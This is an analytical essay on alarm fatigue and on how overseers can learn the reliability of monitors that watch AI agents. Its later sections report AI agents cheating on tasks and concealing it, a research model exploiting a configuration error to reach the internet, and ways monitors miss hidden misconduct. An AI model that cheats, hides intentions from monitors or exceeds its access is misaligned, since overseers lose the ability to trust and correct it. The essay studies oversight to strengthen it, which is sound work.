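Most research on alarm fatigue relies on weaker measures. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Questionnaires were the most common measure. Six publications used direct measurements, such as response times or alarm counts, and only two used laboratory tasks. The review did not assess study quality, so its list of causes and remedies is better evidence of what researchers have proposed than of what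 works.

*Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) surveyed all 39 nurses in a cardiac and transplant unit. Almost all agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to switch alarms off inappropriately. Only about a third said staff respond quickly. These answers show that the nurses consider the problem serious, but the survey didn't measure how many true alarms staff missed.

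### Where "80 to 99% false" comes from

Articles on alarm fatigue often state that between 80% and 99% of hospital alarms are false. Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012) give that range in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* and cite two studies. One, by Schmid and colleagues (2011), covered alarms during heart surgery, and Bitan and colleagues report that about 80% of those alarms were false.

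The other is a 1994 study by Lawless, in which staff of a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms over a week. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, 68% of the alarms were false, staff set off another 26% themselves while handling patients or equipment, and 5.5% led to a change in treatment. So over 94% of the alarms were clinically unimportant, but only 68% were false. Neither study's figures, as these papers report them, reach 99%.

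Other authors give slightly different ranges and definitions. Sowan and colleagues refer to an excessive number of false alarms, "(86%-99.5%)", and *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* repeats those numbers. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives 85% to 99%, but for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant", a category that includes accurate alarms that need no response.

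The two definitions can differ greatly. For this reason, Bonafide and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" and recorded separately whether each alarm was accurate and whether it called for action.

| Alarms | Inaccurate | No action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawless, children's intensive care | 68% | 94.5% |
| Bonafide and colleagues, children's intensive care | 24% | 87% |
| Bonafide and colleagues, children's ward | 61% | 99% |

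On the ward, the monitors' PPV was 39% when every accurate alarm counted as true and 1% when only accurate alarms that required action did. The range of 80% to 99% is not a suitable first estimate for another kind of monitor, especially one that watches AI agents.

### Disbelief, overload and habituation

"Alarm fatigue" covers at least three reasons a person might not respond. With learned disbelief, the overseer notices the alarm but expects it to be false. With overload, the overseer would respond but has too much else to do. With habituation, the overseer's reaction weakens as the signal repeats, so they may barely notice the alarm. Michels and colleagues' proposed definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation, so researchers who adopt it can't easily tell these causes apart.

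Each cause should leave a different pattern in the data and needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Responses fall when | Responses recover when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | More of the alarms are false | More of the alarms prove true | Raise the PPV, or correct the overseer's estimate if it is too low |
| Overload | Alarms and other work pile up | The workload falls | Send each person fewer alarms, or add staff |
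| Habituation | The same signal keeps repeating, even if it is usually true | The signal changes or the person has had a break | Remove repeats, vary the signals and schedule breaks |

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment is good evidence that disbelief leads people to ignore alarms. The alarm system's error rates imply that students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% got about 42 alarms per 100 containers, while those whose alarms had a PPV of 90% got about 73. The 10% group ignored most of its alarms even though it had fewer to deal with. The fourth experiment showed the effect of overload, because students ignored more alarms when they had another task, although the alarms were no less reliable.

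*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of only one more second. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour were enough to add a second. Staff seem to have protected the urgent alarms and let the others wait, which is sensible when there is too much to do. But confirming an alarm isn't the same as examining the patient, so staff may have confirmed some alarms without giving the patient enough attention.

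There is less evidence about habituation. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Someone who had heard the alarms and decided they were false would probably have remembered at least one, so habituation or overload seems more likely than disbelief, though we can't tell which it was from a single death.

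Bonafide and colleagues' results fit all three causes. A nurse whose patient had 80 nonactionable alarms in two hours had more reason to distrust the next one, but had also been interrupted more often and had heard the same sounds more times. Separating disbelief from the other two causes would require comparing nurses who heard the same number of alarms but different shares of true ones. That comparison was impossible on a ward where only 1% of alarms called for action.

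To better test why reviewers leave alarms unopened, the developer in the running example could give some of them a random half of their usual alarms and no extra work. This would keep the PPV at 8.3%, whereas moving to the stricter threshold would make the alarms both fewer and more reliable, and so reveal little about the cause. If these reviewers then opened a larger share of their alarms, disbelief couldn't be the main cause. If changing only the look or sound of the alarms had the same effect in another group, habituation would be the likely explanation, although the novelty might soon wear off.

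Finding the cause matters because the wrong remedy can waste money or do harm. Extra staff won't help much if reviewers have time to open alarms but don't believe them. Telling reviewers to take alarms more seriously won't help those who are already overloaded. And if the PPV is below the threshold at which responding is worthwhile, reviewers who skip alarms are making the right choice, and the developer should improve the monitor.

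Bitan and colleagues tried to improve a hospital monitor by combining readings from several sensors. A loose electrode can look like a dangerous heart rhythm, but it won't also lower the patient's blood pressure. Their alarm for a fast heartbeat with low blood pressure had a PPV of about 80%, but another, for pressure around the heart, was right only once in 24 alarms. Nurses have to be able to recognise a more reliable alarm before it can overcome their disbelief, but the new alarms used the same sounds and lights as the old ones, so nurses couldn't easily tell which were more trustworthy.

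Training may also help, though the evidence is weak. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses in intensive care responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes on the unit caused the improvement.

### Approving what AI agents do

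People who supervise AI agents often get requests for approval as well as alarms. A coding agent may ask the user's permission before running a command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who receive many of these requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They and others call this approval fatigue.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the agent developers Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking a person to approve each action. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

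In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on companies' statements, users' accounts of their own boredom, and research on related activities, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They did not measure approval fatigue themselves. Their conclusion is plausible, and Manzey and colleagues' fourth experiment gives some reason to expect lapses under a heavy workload. But none of this shows how quickly approval fatigue sets in or how many harmful actions people approve because of it.

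*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the consequences by assuming that every request tires the reviewer a little. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions beyond a certain point makes oversight less safe, because they start to approve the dangerous ones along with the rest. The paper acknowledges that it did not study real reviewers, and the best number of requests would depend on how fast people actually tire.

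A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user will approve the other 9,999. Approving without reading can also be rational. If reading a request takes a dollar's worth of time and stopping a harmful action avoids a loss of 5,000 dollars, reading is worthwhile only if more than one request in 5,000 is harmful.

The user and the employer may also have different thresholds. If the user loses time by reading but the employer or its customers would suffer the damage, the user has a reason to approve too quickly even when fully alert, so breaks won't solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and assigning the review to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

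They also propose ways to measure the quality of oversight. An employer could track whether reviewers spend less time on each request, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information. Any of these could be a sign of fatigue, but reviewers also get faster with practice, and they should disagree less if the agents improve.

Planting known errors gives more direct evidence. Suppose the developer in the running example adds 50 fake bad sessions to the alarms each month, and reviewers catch 45 in the first month but only 30 in the sixth. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Overload is the likely cause if reviewers miss the fakes mainly at busy times, but disbelief is more likely if the misses are mainly among low-score alarms, whatever the time of day.

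The 50 fakes would raise the share of true alarms among those reviewers see from 8.3% to 12.3%, which might itself make reviewers more willing to believe an alarm. The overseer has to leave the fakes out of the PPV calculation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of measurement is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people try to score well on it. Reviewers who expect to be marked down for missing a fake may get better at spotting fakes but not misconduct.

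## Telling and showing overseers how reliable alarms are

When reviewers leave alarms unopened because they think too few are true, the developer can tell them the actual share that are true (the PPV). Whether this helps depends on which figure the developer gives and whether reviewers still believe it after a few weeks with the monitor. The developer can also build the information into the alarms or the review process, so reviewers don't have to remember a number.

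### Which figure to state

The developer in the running example could accurately describe the monitor in several ways. It catches 90% of bad sessions, raises no alarm in 99% of harmless ones and classifies 99.0% of all sessions correctly, but only 8.3% of its alarms are true.

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) tested which kind of reliability figure helps people most. Sixty students did a drone task much like Schuler and Yang's. When a detector announced "danger", they could report a threat immediately or open the photographs first, which interrupted their tracking.

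One group learned the detector's overall success rate, and another learned its PPV and NPV. The third learned its hit rate and the share of harmless cases in which it stayed silent. The figures stayed on the screen throughout. Every student worked with two detectors. The worse one had a PPV of 54% and an NPV of 92%, and the better one had a PPV of 78% and an NPV of 97%. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the worse detector's result first.

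| What students learned | Silent rounds they left unchecked | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| PPV and NPV | 84%, 91% | 11.0, 12.2 |
| Overall success rate | 47%, 80% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Hit rate and silence rate for harmless cases | 38%, 60% | 9.9, 11.4 |

Students in the third group scored worst because they kept opening photographs when the detector was silent, even though it was nearly always right in those cases. Du and colleagues point out that a hit rate helps with this decision only together with the base rate, which nobody had told the students. They also cite a 2004 experiment in which Bagheri and Jamieson told operators roughly what the hit rate was and found no clear benefit.

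The figures had no clear effect on how students treated alarms. Even with the better detector, all three groups followed only about half of the alarms without looking at the photographs. Some students said the tracking was boring and they preferred the photographs. So the experiment is good evidence that knowing the NPV helps people trust the detector when it is silent, but it doesn't show that knowing the PPV changes how they respond to alarms.

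With the base rate Du and colleagues set, 30%, the overall success rate worked almost as well as the predictive values, but it probably wouldn't if danger were rare. In the running example, the overall success rate is 99.0%, which could easily lead an overseer to believe nearly every alarm. The developer should give the PPV and NPV instead, preferably as counts such as "90 of last month's 1,089 alarms were true", since people find natural frequencies easier to understand.

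### When experience disagrees with the stated figure

An overseer who has read the PPV will also see how individual alarms turn out. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) compared these two sources of information in two experiments. Participants used an imperfect detection system to help them look for phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving away passwords or money. The experiments varied whether participants read a description of the system's reliability and whether they got feedback.

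Feedback brought people's behaviour and stated trust closer to what the system's reliability justified. The description raised their stated trust but did not change their behaviour. A company that judged its briefing by asking reviewers how much they trusted the monitor could conclude that the briefing had worked, even though the reviewers were responding to alarms as before.

Telling people how accurate a model is can change their behaviour, at least at first. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had 1,994 people predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. Some read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others got no figure. All saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, they read on a screen that the model had been right in 80% of the first 20 cases.

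Before that screen, people who had read a high figure were more likely to switch from their own answer to the model's. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Afterwards it still had an effect, but accounted for only 1.4%.

In a second experiment, some participants had a model that was right in only 55% of the first 20 cases. After learning this, those who had read that its accuracy was 60% followed it about as often as those who had read 90%. In a third experiment, the stated figures were 50% and 90%, and the figure people had read still had an effect after they had seen the model do badly. Yin and colleagues suspect that the effect lasted because the two figures were further apart.

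People may also give too much weight to a short record. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same task with more information on the screen and found that observed accuracy generally affected people's trust more than the model's stated confidence did. They describe this as possible over-reliance, because the observed accuracy came from so few cases. A model that is right in 16 of 20 cases could have a real accuracy from 58% to 92%.

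In the running example, the developer should warn a new overseer that the first 20 checks may well find no true alarms, so that a bad first week doesn't make the stated figure seem wrong.

### Overstating the reliability

In 1995, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller tried to counter the cry-wolf effect by telling participants that false alarms were rarer than they really were. The participants responded to more alarms.

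The gain may not last, because overseers who check alarms will see how many are false. In the running example, the developer might claim that half of the alarms are true, and an overseer might give this claim as much weight as 20 checked alarms. The overseer's estimate would then fall to 30% after 20 checks that find two true alarms, to 15% after 100 checks that find eight, and to 9% after a month of checking every alarm. Overseers who rarely check alarms would believe the false claim longest, and they are also the least likely to notice when it leads them to a bad decision.

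At the costs given earlier, suspending an agent without reading the session is the cheaper choice only if more than 95% of alarms are true. An overseer who believed a claim that 97% were true would stop harmless work 999 times a month, wasting about a million dollars to prevent $450,000 of damage.

Overseers who discover the lie will also have good reason to doubt the next figure, even if it is true. Yin and colleagues found signs that people trusted a model more after learning that it had been more accurate than they were, but not if it had done much worse than advertised. And the employer would be holding overseers responsible for decisions based on a number it knew to be false.

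It isn't clear whether telling people how often alarms are right would make them respond less. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, cites a 2003 finding by Bliss that people who knew the positive predictive value (PPV) of a fairly reliable alarm system were less likely to respond to every alarm. It also cites a 1996 argument by Papastavrou and Lehto that people who know the PPV comply more, because they expect some false alarms and don't conclude that the system is broken.

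An honest developer can tell reviewers why checking is worthwhile along with the PPV: "One alarm in twelve is true, and checking is worthwhile if more than one in a hundred is." Reviewers then have a reason to open alarms they expect to be false. If the PPV is below the threshold, checking more alarms wouldn't be worth the effort, and misleading reviewers into doing so would only hide the monitor's weakness.

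### Grading alarms by how likely danger is

A single PPV hides large differences between alarms. Of the running example's 1,089 alarms, 189 have high suspicion scores, and 31.7% of those are true, compared with 3.3% of the other 900. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows this difference by using a second threshold. Cases that pass only the lower threshold produce a warning, perhaps in yellow, and those that pass both produce a red alarm.

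Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alerts in 1988. People did a tracking task and also judged whether a display of four numbers contained a signal, while alerts from a simulated monitor showed how likely a signal was. The alerts could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Only four people took part, so the study was little more than a demonstration.

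In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. An ordinary alarm had a PPV of 43%. The graded version flagged the same number of containers but divided them into 16 red alarms with a PPV of 88% and 52 yellow warnings with a PPV of 29%. When participants couldn't check a container themselves, they acted on about 70% of the ordinary alarms. With the graded version, they acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions.

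Among other participants, who could check the alarms, those with ordinary alarms checked 92% of them, while those with graded alarms checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. The two groups made about equally few mistakes, but the group with graded alarms had more time for its other task and did better at it. Having more time for other work is probably the main benefit of graded alarms for an overseer who can open the case behind an alarm.

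Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 students either ordinary alarms or alarms with two or three grades of reliability. The students with three grades made the fewest wrong decisions. They acted on all 16 of the most reliable alarms, 12 of the 18 in the middle grade and only one of the 34 in the lowest. They largely behaved as if they had an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold.

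A stricter threshold alone might have done as well. A later experiment from the same laboratory compared the designs directly and found that people missed the fewest faults with an ordinary alarm set to a strict threshold. That alarm missed more faults than the others did, but people acted nearly every time it went off, which more than made up for this.

In the experiment with 44 students, grading the alerts prevented unnecessary repairs but didn't reduce missed faults. The cry-wolf effect shifted to the lower-graded alerts, which students tended to ignore. Ignoring them was mostly the right choice. In this experiment a missed fault was as bad as an unnecessary repair, so acting on an alert was worthwhile only if it was more likely true than false.

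In the running example, ignoring the lower grade would be a mistake, because checking the 900 low-score alarms costs $45,000 and prevents $150,000 of damage. A developer who introduces grades should therefore explain that a yellow alarm means "check this later", and track how many yellow alarms reviewers open.

Not every test has favoured graded alerts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that three-level alerts for conflicts between aircraft had no benefit over two-level ones. The levels reflected the distance between the aircraft, which isn't quite the same as the chance that an alert is true.

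Showing a raw confidence score may help overseers less than showing a graded alarm. In the speed-dating task, Rechkemmer and Yin displayed the model's confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people think the prediction was more likely to be correct, but it had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The people with graded alarms had practised with feedback on their mistakes, so they had a chance to learn how often alarms of each colour were right. Someone who doesn't know how often predictions with a confidence score of 0.8 are right learns little from seeing that score.

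Grades also conflict with the earlier advice to hide the monitor's score until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The developer can avoid the conflict by ordering the queue by grade and leaving the grade off the page where the reviewer reads the session.

### Keeping a running record on the screen

People learn a lot from results but remember them poorly, so an obvious design is to keep the tally for them. The monitor's screen would show how many alarms reviewers have checked, how many were true and how uncertain the resulting estimate is.

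No study seems to have tested such a display directly, but related experiments give some guidance. Du and colleagues describe a study by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, who compared four ways of showing predictive values in a simulated combat task. Participants relied on the automated aid more appropriately with an integrated display than with a separate one, and more appropriately with a random mesh pattern than with a pie chart. Du and colleagues also describe an experiment by Fletcher and others, in which rings showing how likely each sonar return was to be a target didn't seem to help people tell targets from noise.

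It therefore seems sensible to put the record next to the alarm, where overseers already look. In the running example, after a month in which reviewers checked 200 random alarms and 1,000 random silent sessions, the record might contain the following.

| Part of the record | What the overseer would read |
|---|---|
| All alarms | 17 of 200 checked were true, about 1 in 12. The real share is probably between 5% and 13%. |
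| High-score alarms | 11 of 35 were true (range 19% to 48%). |
| Low-score alarms | 6 of 165 were true (range 2% to 8%). |
| Undecided | 4 of the 200 are still open. If all 4 prove true, the overall share will be 10.5%. |
| Silent sessions | 0 of 1,000 contained misconduct. The real share could be as high as 3 in 1,000. |
| When to check | Checking is worthwhile if more than 1 alarm in 100 is true. |
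| Period and versions | Alarms raised in November, with one monitor version, one agent version and one threshold. |

The ranges matter because participants in Yin and colleagues' study saw a percentage without a range, and it influenced them after just 20 cases. A range might make overseers more cautious, though some will surely read only the middle number. The line about silent sessions should stop them from taking "0 of 1,000" as proof that the monitor misses nothing. A rate of three in 1,000 would mean almost 300 undetected bad sessions a month, more than three times the number the monitor catches.

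When the same screen shows the checking threshold, the overseer can see that low-score alarms are worth checking even at the bottom of their range.

If the percentage in the record changed after every verdict, overseers might react to each change, since the latest result strongly affects people's estimates. Updating it once a week or after every 50 checks would hide most of these changes. A sudden real change in reliability would then take longer to appear, so the display could also show a notice if the latest results fell far outside the range.

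If reviewers open only the most suspicious alarms, or mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones, a running record displayed without the weighting and corrections described earlier will give a misleading figure, with a narrow range that makes it look precise. The display should show how reviewers chose the cases and when someone last measured the reviewers' error rates.

### Planting test cases

Airports use threat image projection to test baggage screeners, who almost never find a real weapon or explosive. The system inserts pictures of these items into X-ray images of passengers' bags. After the screener reports the item or lets the bag through, a message reveals that it was a test. The computer records the result, so the airport learns what share of the planted items each screener finds.

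The developer in the running example could do the same with staged sessions in which an agent copies a password. Adding these sessions to the queue of alarms would test only the reviewers. If reviewers confirm 45 of 50, their true confirmation rate for such cases is probably between 79% and 96%. The overseer can use this estimate to correct the measured PPV.

The developer can also feed staged sessions to the monitor before the flagging step. If the monitor flags 90 of 100, its hit rate for that kind of misconduct is probably between 83% and 94%. Reviewers checking silent sessions at random would need about 13,000 clean results to establish a hit rate of even 80%. Staging takes far less work, but it can't measure how well the monitor detects misconduct that nobody thought to stage, so the overseer still needs some random checks.

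Old alarms that experts have judged false are also useful test cases. Planting them shows how often reviewers confirm a false alarm, an error that distorts the PPV more than overlooking true alarms does. It also stops reviewers from assuming that every planted case is misconduct.

People miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so planted cases should help reviewers stay attentive. This matters most for silent sessions, where reviewers will rarely find real misconduct. With 20 planted cases mixed into 1,000 sessions, reviewers would see one in every 50 sessions on average, and the message after each would show them whether they had caught it.

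It is less certain how much this would help reviewers detect real misconduct. If the staged sessions all involve copied passwords, reviewers may become very good at spotting those but still miss an agent that switches off a test. They may also learn to recognise staged sessions, perhaps from an unusual user name or a session that is too short. The developer should vary the cases and keep replacing them.

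Planting also makes danger seem more common to the overseer than it is. If the developer adds 50 staged cases to 200 random alarms, about 27% of the alarms will seem to be true, more than three times the real PPV.

The system should therefore tell the reviewer that a case was staged as soon as they have recorded a verdict, before anyone suspends an agent or calls a customer. The running record should leave staged cases out of the PPV and list them on a separate line. Even with an accurate record, a reviewer who has just caught several staged thefts may still feel that thefts are common, which is another reason to keep the tally of real cases in view.

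### Teaching overseers the cues

Training can teach overseers which alarms are likely to be true, by explaining which details to look at and letting them practise.

In the first of two experiments in *An investigation of training* (Bliss and Chancey, 2014), 80 students watched a simulated security screen while solving a word search. Some received training in how to respond to alarms, based on either spatial patterns, timing or a single sensor, and the others received none. The trained students reacted faster and more appropriately. Students also did better when the alarms were more reliable.

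The second experiment compared three ways of teaching one cue, the time between a sensor's activity and the alarm. Fifty-six students practised estimating intervals by simple repetition, with feedback, or with feedback and a method of dividing the interval into smaller parts. All three groups did about equally well. This shows that the extra feedback added little, but not that training is useless, since every group had some training.

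The students mostly used the reliability figure they had been given. *Training time estimation to improve alarm reactions*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that they responded faster and more appropriately to the less reliable alarms, the reverse of the first experiment's result. A prominent PPV may lead people to neglect the details of individual alarms, but an overseer who has read that one alarm in twelve is right still needs to know which alarms are more likely than that to be right.

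The research on learning from cues described earlier suggests telling overseers how each detail relates to the truth, because outcomes alone teach this slowly. Practice cases can also mislead overseers if the mix of true and false alarms is unrealistic. Suppose, as before, that the agent opened a password file in 54 of the 90 sessions with true alarms and 54 of the 999 with false ones, so half of all alarms with this detail are true. A trainer who wanted plenty of examples of true alarms might build a practice set from 50 true alarms and 50 false ones. About 30 of the true alarms and three of the false ones would involve a password file, so trainees would learn that such alarms are true more than 90% of the time.

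The trainer can use the balanced set to teach people what misconduct looks like, then finish with true and false alarms in their real proportions. A final set of 200 alarms would contain about 17 true ones, enough to show trainees that most alarms they open will be false. Bliss and Chancey caution that researchers still need to repeat their experiments with realistic tasks and experienced operators.

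### Letting overseers set the threshold

An overseer who knows the consequences of a false alarm could adjust the monitor accordingly. Botzer and colleagues tested how well people do this. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students decided whether to make or discard each product in a series, based only on a red or green light. After every ten products, they could change the threshold at which the light turned red.

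Either 15% or 85% of the products were faulty. In some batches students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed. As students tried out thresholds, one group saw the resulting PPV and NPV, another saw the hit rate and false-positive rate, and a third saw neither. The first group lost an average of 8.7 points per product, the second 9.9 and the third 11.8, though only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant. The groups ranked in the same order in a second experiment with 57 students.

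No group chose the best thresholds. Students who saw the PPV and NPV adjusted well to the share of faulty products, but everyone adjusted too little to the costs. When the costs were reversed, the students in the first experiment moved the threshold less than a third as far as they should have. Botzer and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Lehto and others, in which people who set their own thresholds did nearly as well as people whose thresholds were set automatically at the optimum, though about 30% of the adjustments people made went in the wrong direction.

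Many students said they looked for a threshold that made them about 95% sure of one kind of answer and about 85% sure of the other. This worked acceptably when faults were common, but it would work poorly in the running example. Misconduct there is so rare that the NPV is above 99.9% at any threshold, so an overseer who followed the rule would keep raising the threshold to improve the PPV.

If the monitor's scores follow the usual bell-shaped curves, which fit both of the settings described earlier, raising the PPV to 80% would lower the hit rate to about 47%. The monitor would then raise only about 59 alarms a month, but it would miss 53 bad sessions instead of 10, and the monthly saving would fall from about 396,000 dollars to 232,000. The original threshold has a PPV of 8.3%, yet its saving is within about 1% of the best possible at those costs.

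The PPV and NPV are the best figures for deciding how to respond to a monitor, but they may be bad ones for setting its threshold when danger is rare. It would probably help to show overseers how many true alarms, false alarms and misses each threshold would produce in a month of work, and the total cost. The developer could calculate this from old sessions with known verdicts, though it would still have to estimate the misses.

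Overseers may also prefer a monitor that raises few alarms because they have to read the false ones, while someone else usually suffers from the misses. The developer could let them propose a new threshold and have a second person approve it. Each change of threshold also requires a new count of true and false alarms, so an overseer who adjusted the monitor every week would never collect enough results to know its PPV.

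These designs solve different problems, so the choice depends on what is preventing the overseer from learning or using the PPV.

| Design | Obstacle it removes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the PPV and NPV | A new overseer has no results to learn from | A few surprising results outweigh the figure, or it goes out of date |
| Graded alarms | One PPV hides large differences between alarms | Overseers ignore lower grades that are still worth checking |
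| Running record with ranges | Overseers remember few results and give recent ones too much weight | Biased checks or wrong verdicts make the figure wrong |
| Planted test cases | Real misconduct is too rare to test reviewers or measure misses | They cover only staged kinds of misconduct and make danger seem common |
| Training on cues | Single results are too weak to teach which details matter | Practice sets with too many true alarms teach too much trust |
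| User-set thresholds | The factory setting doesn't suit local costs | Overseers pursue a high PPV and accept too many misses |

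## A worked case: learning the reliability of a monitor that watches AI agents

In March 2026, OpenAI used a language model to read its own coding agents' finished sessions, and people reviewed the more severe alarms. By late October, OpenAI listed four automated layers before the human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

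Extra layers can spare reviewers many false alarms, but each layer can also drop true ones. Suppose each layer drops the sessions it classifies as harmless and passes on 90% of the bad ones it receives. After four layers, only 66% of the bad sessions would reach a person. A hit rate measured on one layer would therefore overstate the hit rate of the whole system.

The reviewers would judge only the alarms that passed every layer. To learn what the earlier layers got wrong, someone would have to review a random sample of the sessions each layer dropped.

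### What the published counts can give

IT Brief UK reported figures OpenAI released in March. In five months, the system had monitored tens of millions of coding trajectories (records of an agent's steps). About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke or imitate misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

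Nobody can calculate a PPV from these figures, because they don't include the number of alerts that reviewers confirmed. Counting red-teaming alerts as true alarms could also inflate the PPV. If 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming and reviewers confirmed 100 of the other 400, the PPV on real work would be 25%, but counting the 600 tests as true alarms would raise it to 70%.

The figures put a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, and a conversation is about the same unit as a trajectory, at most about one harmless session in 20,000 set off a moderate alert, far below the 1% in the running example. The PPV could still be low if real misconduct of that severity is rarer than one session in 20,000.

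There were no real alerts at the highest severity level, so the PPV is undefined there. The agents may never have schemed, or the monitor may have missed it when they did.

OpenAI has since described at least one serious alarm that was true. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers models still in research and those that employees use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

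A pause that long is disruptive, so a company would want to be nearly sure the alarm was right before ordering one. OpenAI also pauses a research model's work automatically if the model reaches the internet. This automatic pause is easier to justify because a computer can establish whether a network connection was made, so few such alarms should be false.

### Why matching employees' reports is a weak test

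OpenAI also said in March that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and had found others that people might have overlooked. The implied hit rate of 100% applies only to misconduct that employees notice.

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions. In 40 of them, the misconduct is obvious enough for an employee to report it, and the monitor flags all 40. In the other 60, the misconduct is well hidden, and the monitor flags only 20. The monitor would then have flagged every session that employees reported but missed 40 of the 100 bad sessions. Even a thousand such reports wouldn't reveal those misses, because the misconduct that employees notice most easily is also the easiest for the monitor to detect.

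OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic and has people red-team the system. Recorded incidents have the same weakness as employees' reports, because someone had to notice each one. Simulated attacks have the limits described earlier for staged sessions, and audits have those described for random checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents monitoring as one of several methods, each with shortcomings.

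METR (2026) was more hopeful in June, after examining OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model cheated and concealed its misbehaviour, some of them found by internal monitoring. METR considered this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking.

Part of METR's reasoning was that OpenAI had refrained from training against the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Such training can push a model to hide its intentions, so without it a plan is more likely to appear where the monitor can see it. This is a reasonable argument about misconduct that takes planning, provided the model plans in writing. But the incidents were fairly overt, as METR noted, and catching overt misconduct is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch hidden misconduct.

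*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers also found gaps in the monitoring, so a lack of alarms isn't evidence of a high hit rate.

### Records that go out of date in months

A hospital may use the same bedside monitor for years, but AI developers replace both the agents and the models that watch them every few months. METR was assessing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was also changing its monitoring system while Rein and Kaufman studied it, and the findings they published in October apply to the system as it stood on July 21.

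Each replacement can change the PPV. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI tests whether its monitors can detect a new model's unsafe actions before employees use it outside the research environment. Overseers can use those tests to update their estimate of the hit rate for the kinds of misconduct tested, but they can't measure the new base rate until the agent has done some ordinary work.

### When honest failure looks like cheating

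AI agents often fail at their tasks without misbehaving, and a failed session can look a lot like a dishonest one. An agent that wrongly reports its work as finished may have lied, or it may have made a mistake and not noticed.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to test whether monitors can tell cheating from honest failure. An agent had to check a set of orders against delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without proper evidence. An agent that recorded the wrong quantities by honest mistake could get the same inflated score.

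To label each run, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions and looked for either kind of cheating, then undid the suspect step to see whether the score fell. The 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, included 14 attempts to cheat, 35 honest failures and nine honest successes. He excluded the other two runs from the comparison because they used a different trick.

The monitors judged the same runs using the same evidence. One set of instructions listed two forbidden actions and required a checklist. The other required separate judgments on whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had manipulated the score. The last column is the PPV calculated from the counts.

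| Monitor | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | Honest successes flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B with checklist | 13 | 20 | 4 of 9 | 35% |
| Llama 8B with two questions | 4 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 100% |
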